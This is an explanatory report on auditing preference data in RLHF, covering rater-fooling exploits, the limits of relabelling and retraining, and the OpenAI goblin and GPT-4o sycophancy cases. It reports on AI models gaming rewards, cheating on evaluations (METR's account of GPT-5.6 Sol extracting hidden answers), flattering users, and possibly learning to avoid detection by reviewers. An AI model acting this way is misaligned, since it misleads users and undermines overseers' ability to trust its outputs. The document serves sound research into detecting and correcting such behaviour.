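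The argument requires ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, to be small compared with everything at stake. A booking program whose mistakes waste an afternoon probably meets this condition. A program that silently corrupts a company's backups may not, because the damage could be permanent before anyone notices. Christiano also acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee applies to convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and that neural network losses are not convex. He expects something similar to hold in practice and says the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

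Of the assumptions in Christiano's argument, a good objective matters most for preference data. He assumes it deliberately to separate the problem of choosing what to optimise from that of failures under new conditions. If the labels come from raters whom the policy fools, continued training will steadily produce answers that fool raters. He warns that the situation can then get worse through thousands of small changes, each of which people fail to understand. So his argument supports refreshed audits only where experts can judge the answers correctly and soon enough.

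A security engineer would object that the argument treats failures too much like accidents. Random audits work well against accidents, which occur at some rate whether or not anyone is checking, but an optimiser is more like an attacker who keeps trying until something gets through. PPO training for Llama 2-Chat used 512 answers per iteration for 200 to 400 iterations, so a run generated about 102,000 to 205,000 answers. An exploit that appeared in 0.01% of them would have turned up 10 to 20 times even if it never spread, and training could have reinforced it each time. Experts who reviewed 200 answers would have had about a 2% chance of seeing it.

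The objection is most serious if training makes exploits harder to recognise as well as more common. Wen and colleagues found signs of this among people with limited time, who approved more of the model's wrong programs after it was trained. Suppose experts review 200 answers a round and at first recognise every exploit they see, but their sensitivity halves each time the exploit's odds double. The expected number of detections then never rises above 0.02 a round. By the time the exploit had spread from 0.01% to 45% of answers, the experts would have had less than a one-in-four chance of finding it even once, compared with near certainty if their sensitivity had stayed the same.

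Nobody has measured whether experts with an hour and the right tools lose sensitivity in this way. Training rewards the policy for high scores from the reward model, which learns from raters, so the pressure to mislead experts is indirect unless developers also train on the experts' verdicts. A more persuasive demonstration should make little difference when an expert can test a program on thousands of random calendars, but it might make a great deal of difference when a legal or medical answer leaves out something important. A developer can check for a decline by repeating the planted-exploit test every round with exploits from recent checkpoints. With 62 planted answers, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 50% would usually be obvious.

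## What happens after an audit finds an exploit

By the time experts confirm an exploit, it may have affected the raters' labels, the reward model and the policy, and correcting one does not correct the others. If raters learn to test booking programs properly, the reward model will still give high scores to misleading demonstrations until the developer retrains it. The policy will keep producing them until further training trains it not to.

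### Six responses and what they leave

| Response | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel affected comparisons | The training data | The reward model and the policy, until the developer retrains them |
| Retrain raters | Future labels | Labels already collected |
| Change the instructions | Choices that followed an unclear or mistaken rule | Defects that raters cannot see |
| Retrain the reward model | The scores | Habits the policy already has |
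| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Whatever training has added since | The cause, and any exploit older than the checkpoint |
| Stop the run | Further growth | The labels, the reward model and the current policy |

Relabelling only the pairs that experts reviewed barely reduces the exploit's lead. Suppose raters chose the answer with the exploit in 70% of the comparisons where it was worse, which gives it a lead of 0.85. If experts reviewed 350 of 20,000 comparisons at random, they saw about 1.75% of the affected ones. After the developer corrects those labels, the exploit still wins 68.8% of the affected comparisons, with a lead of 0.79. The developer would have to relabel about 29% of the affected comparisons to remove the lead, and 57% to reverse it to −0.85. The developer therefore needs a quick way to find the other affected comparisons, such as running every booking program on the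 calendar that exposed program B.

Finding more of the bad labels does not guarantee a better model. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compared methods for detecting deliberately corrupted labels in image classification and removed the same number of examples with each. On two pairs of image classes, one method scored higher than a closely related method on both measures of detection, but the models retrained after its removals performed worse on both pairs. A developer should therefore judge a relabelling by how often the retrained model still rewards the exploit.

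Some problems remain even when the labels are perfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its preferences. Even with error-free labels, picking the answers that the small models scored highest could lower the true score. Noisy labels and smaller datasets made this worse. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout report that training on correctly labelled outcomes can make a model more inclined to exploit its tests. They produced the effect with a form of context distillation, which trains a model on answers it wrote under a different prompt. In a follow-up analysis of the model's written reasoning, discussed under that report, 32% of the examples stated an intention to pass the tests, so an example with a correct final answer can still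 teach a bad way of reaching it.

The expert's notes therefore matter for the repair. *hacktrace* (2026) trained detectors on coding problems where the model could edit its own tests. It measured how often a detector ranked a positive case above a negative one for the same problem, where 50% is chance. Detectors trained on successful exploits ranked successes correctly 88% to 99% of the time, but attempts only 13% to 65% of the time. Detectors trained on attempts ranked attempts correctly 96% to 100% of the time. An auditor should likewise record a demonstration that avoids the hard cases, even if the program handles them.

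Retraining raters works faster if the developer also deals with their old labels. Suppose the retrained raters choose the worse answer 10% of the time instead of 70%. The developer then needs one new label on affected pairs for every two old ones just to cancel the old preference for the worse answer. Throwing away all the old data would be quicker but wasteful. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reward models trained on the preferences from every round produced better policies than those trained only on the latest round. The simulated labels were all correct, so this result supports keeping the unaffected comparisons, but not the ones that contain the exploit.

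Retraining the reward model may also fail to fix a policy that has already overoptimised too far. When the same researchers started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves little for a better reward model to reinforce. Restarting from the original model avoided this problem. Returning partway to the original model, by blending its weights with the new ones, helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

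These repairs don't affect a model that another team has already begun to train. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI eventually found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward signal for that personality favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

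OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it also had the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress it. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and many examples had entered the supervised fine-tuning data. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a more harmful exploit could spread the same way. A developer that finds an exploit should trace which later datasets and models have used the affected outputs.

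### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes reviewers notice a problem and the developer releases the model anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

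The offline evaluations, which tested the model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and released the update, completing the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

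Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the company had identified the problem before release but still had no way to measure it.

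The A/B tests were poorly suited to settle the question. OpenAI says the tests measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that counts those ratings. Testing with more users would only have made the result look more certain, just as adding raters does when an exploit fools them.

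The testers needed a specific question, such as "Does this answer endorse a plan or belief that a competent adviser would challenge?" They could have used it to judge the old and new versions' answers to the same 200 prompts, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If only the new version failed on 20 prompts and only the old one failed on 6, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. OpenAI also needed to set a rule, before the review, for what result would delay the release. Without one, the decision-makers had to weigh a feeling against favourable numbers when the launch was already prepared.

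Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, noting that odd models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky when there are around a hundred or more other signals to check. A company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. A better policy is to run a short, specific audit when someone feels uneasy, and to base the release decision on the result.

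OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an opt-in trial with interested users. It also said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. This gives reviewers' findings weight they previously lacked, but OpenAI did not specify how strong a finding must be to block a launch.

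Rolling back the update did not remove the problem because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that the company kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. Auditing the earlier version with the same question would have shown how much of the problem the rollback could fix.

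### Why used items stop being independent

Audited items can lose their independence, just as the A/B tests did. If the developer trains the reward model on a relabelled booking pair, the model can get that pair right without learning anything general about demonstrations, so its score on the pair no longer indicates how it will treat new programs.

An item becomes a less reliable test even if the developer only uses it to choose between models or instructions. Suppose a developer trains 20 reward models, each of which is right on 70% of all pairs, and keeps the one that does best on 100 audited items. If the models' errors are independent, the winner will score about 78% on those items but only 70% on fresh ones. Scores on a gold set are inflated in the same way when the developer repeatedly adjusts the training instructions until raters do well on that set.

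Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the effect can be. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check a result. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 random features each, and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no method could predict better than 50%. Their analyst looked for features that seemed related to the label, kept those that showed the same relationship in the holdout, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the holdout but at chance on fresh data, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the features.

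They also propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which limits what each check reveals about the holdout. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a randomly perturbed threshold, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false 63% result. For a holdout of n items, the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about n².

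Gold sets are too small to benefit from this guarantee. The theorem requires more than a million holdout items for 20 questions, an error of at most 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. The experiment worked with 10,000 because Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires. Their main guarantee also assumes that every item comes independently from one fixed distribution, but a policy's answers keep changing during training. Thresholdout could therefore prevent overfitting to a large gold set, but the set would still become outdated as the policy changes.

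For most developers it is simpler to divide the items by purpose. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division for scientists, who would form hypotheses on exploration data and confirm them on a separate set before publication. Preference data needs three groups, because raters are also under test:

- training items, which the developer uses to correct the reward model and teach raters about the exploit
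- gold items, for checking raters
- measurement items, which nobody uses until the developer wants to know whether the repair worked

The developer should assign comparisons to the groups at random before seeing the verdicts, and keep near-identical prompts in the same group so that training items don't reveal measurement items. The measurement group must include ordinary comparisons as well as exploits, or it can't be used to estimate how common exploits are. Items can later move from measurement to rater checks and from there to training, but not back. The split reduces precision. For example, if a developer reserves 150 of 350 weekly reviews for measurement and experts find no exploits in them, the prevalence could still be 2%.

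The developer also has to decide before the final measurement how to count answers that use a known exploit, because the choice can change the result substantially. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method counts those attempts as failures, which gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

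### How correction can favour what experts miss

Sealed measurement items protect against overfitting to old verdicts, but the same experts' blind spots can also affect new ones. Suppose a policy has two exploits that earn the same reward and start in 1% of comparisons each. Experts notice the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. Between audits, training doubles the prevalence of both, and each correction removes the share that experts notice. Each round, the first exploit shrinks to a fifth of its previous prevalence (2 × 0.1), while the second grows by 80% (2 × 0.9).

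| Corrections so far | Easily noticed exploit | Easily missed exploit | Total | Found by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.59% |

After two corrections, experts find 64% fewer exploits than at the start, although the true total has risen by 64%. With 200 reviews a round, they would expect to find two cases at first and about one after the third correction, so they could not tell from their counts that the total had nearly tripled. Without the doubling, the corrections would help, but far less than experts would infer from their findings. The total would fall from 2% to 0.73%, while the share they find would fall from 1% to 0.07%.

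The selection can be stronger if the developer puts the experts' verdicts into the reward. Let c be the average penalty when experts notice an exploit. With its lead Δ, the experts' sensitivity s and the KL weight β as before, training to the optimum now multiplies the exploit's odds by

exp((Δ − cs)/β)

In an example with Δ = 0.85, c = 1 and β = 0.1, both exploits start at 0.01% of answers. The first exploit's average penalty of 0.9 slightly outweighs its lead, so its share falls to about 0.006%. The second exploit's odds rise about 1,800-fold, and its share reaches about 15%. Raising the penalty would help, but c would have to be 8.5 to keep the second exploit's odds from rising, and experts' false alarms would then do much more damage.

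This can happen without the policy learning to hide anything. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. The researchers compared the wrong answers it accepted before and after training. In 9 of 11 cases, the error made up at least as large a share of those answers before training as after. They conclude that the checker selected errors the model already made, and they detected no growth in exploitation during training. They call this part of the work exploratory and caution that it relied on a sample of only five. The checker also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when a developer repeatedly corrects the flaws it finds.

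### Telling improvement from concealment

A fall in audit findings is good news only if the experts' sensitivity has not fallen too. Developers can test this directly by planting exploits, provided some are subtle. In the example above, an expert would catch 90% of the plants in every round if they were all like the first exploit, but only 50% if there were equal numbers of each kind. The developer should therefore report sensitivity separately for each kind of exploit and ask people outside the audit team to make some of the plants.

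Training a separate model to exploit a known loophole produces more natural planted examples than writing them by hand. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) did this with loopholes such as a hint that gives away the answer to a maths problem. The researchers counted a response as an exploit if it earned the reward with the loophole but not without it. For the booking task, a developer could reward a model for passing tests that contain no nested bookings, then use a full set of tests to identify the programs that only looked correct. Experts would review these programs without knowing where they came from.

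Researchers can also plant a loophole to test whether a repair works. *Steering RL Training* compares each intervention with a model trained in an environment that has no loophole. A successful intervention should reduce exploitation to that model's level or below without making performance worse. A penalty that removes misleading demonstrations by making the policy write worse programs would fail this standard. A repair that passes the test may still fail on exploits that nobody has thought to plant.

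To look for unknown exploits, the developer can send a random sample of the comparisons that experts judged clean to stronger reviewers, who have more time, better tools or a different specialty. Suppose these reviewers notice either exploit 80% of the time and check 300 of these comparisons in each round. They would find about 2 instances at the start and about 13 after the third correction, while the first experts' findings fell by 41%. If the policy had really improved, the stronger reviewers' count would have fallen too.

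A second reviewer is much less useful if they have the same blind spots as the first. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. A developer could do the same with two experts' findings. If 200 comparisons contain exploits, 100 of one kind and 100 of another, each expert might find about 100 cases, with 82 found by both. The standard estimate of the total would then be 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. This is too low because both experts tend to notice the same exploit, so their findings overlap heavily and the audit looks more complete than it is.

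Testing why the policy behaves as it does can help where reviewing its answers does not. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes instilling a belief in a model about what its grader rewards and checking whether its behaviour changes. The model may change its behaviour because it thinks the user wants the same thing, so the test makes the grader's supposed preference conflict with what the user or developer wants. A model that sides with the grader has a motive to exploit whatever its reviewers overlook, even if they no longer find any exploits.

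METR applies the same caution to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less overt misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a choice that reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. It adds that outsiders cannot rule out learned evasion with an ordinary evaluation before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

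An audit can follow the same principle by keeping the stronger reviewers' verdicts out of training, so that training doesn't directly reward the policy for getting past them. This is hard to maintain when the reviewers find something serious. A developer that learns of a program corrupting customers' backups has to correct the problem, and once it has trained on the verdict, it needs different reviewers or tests to check whether the correction worked.
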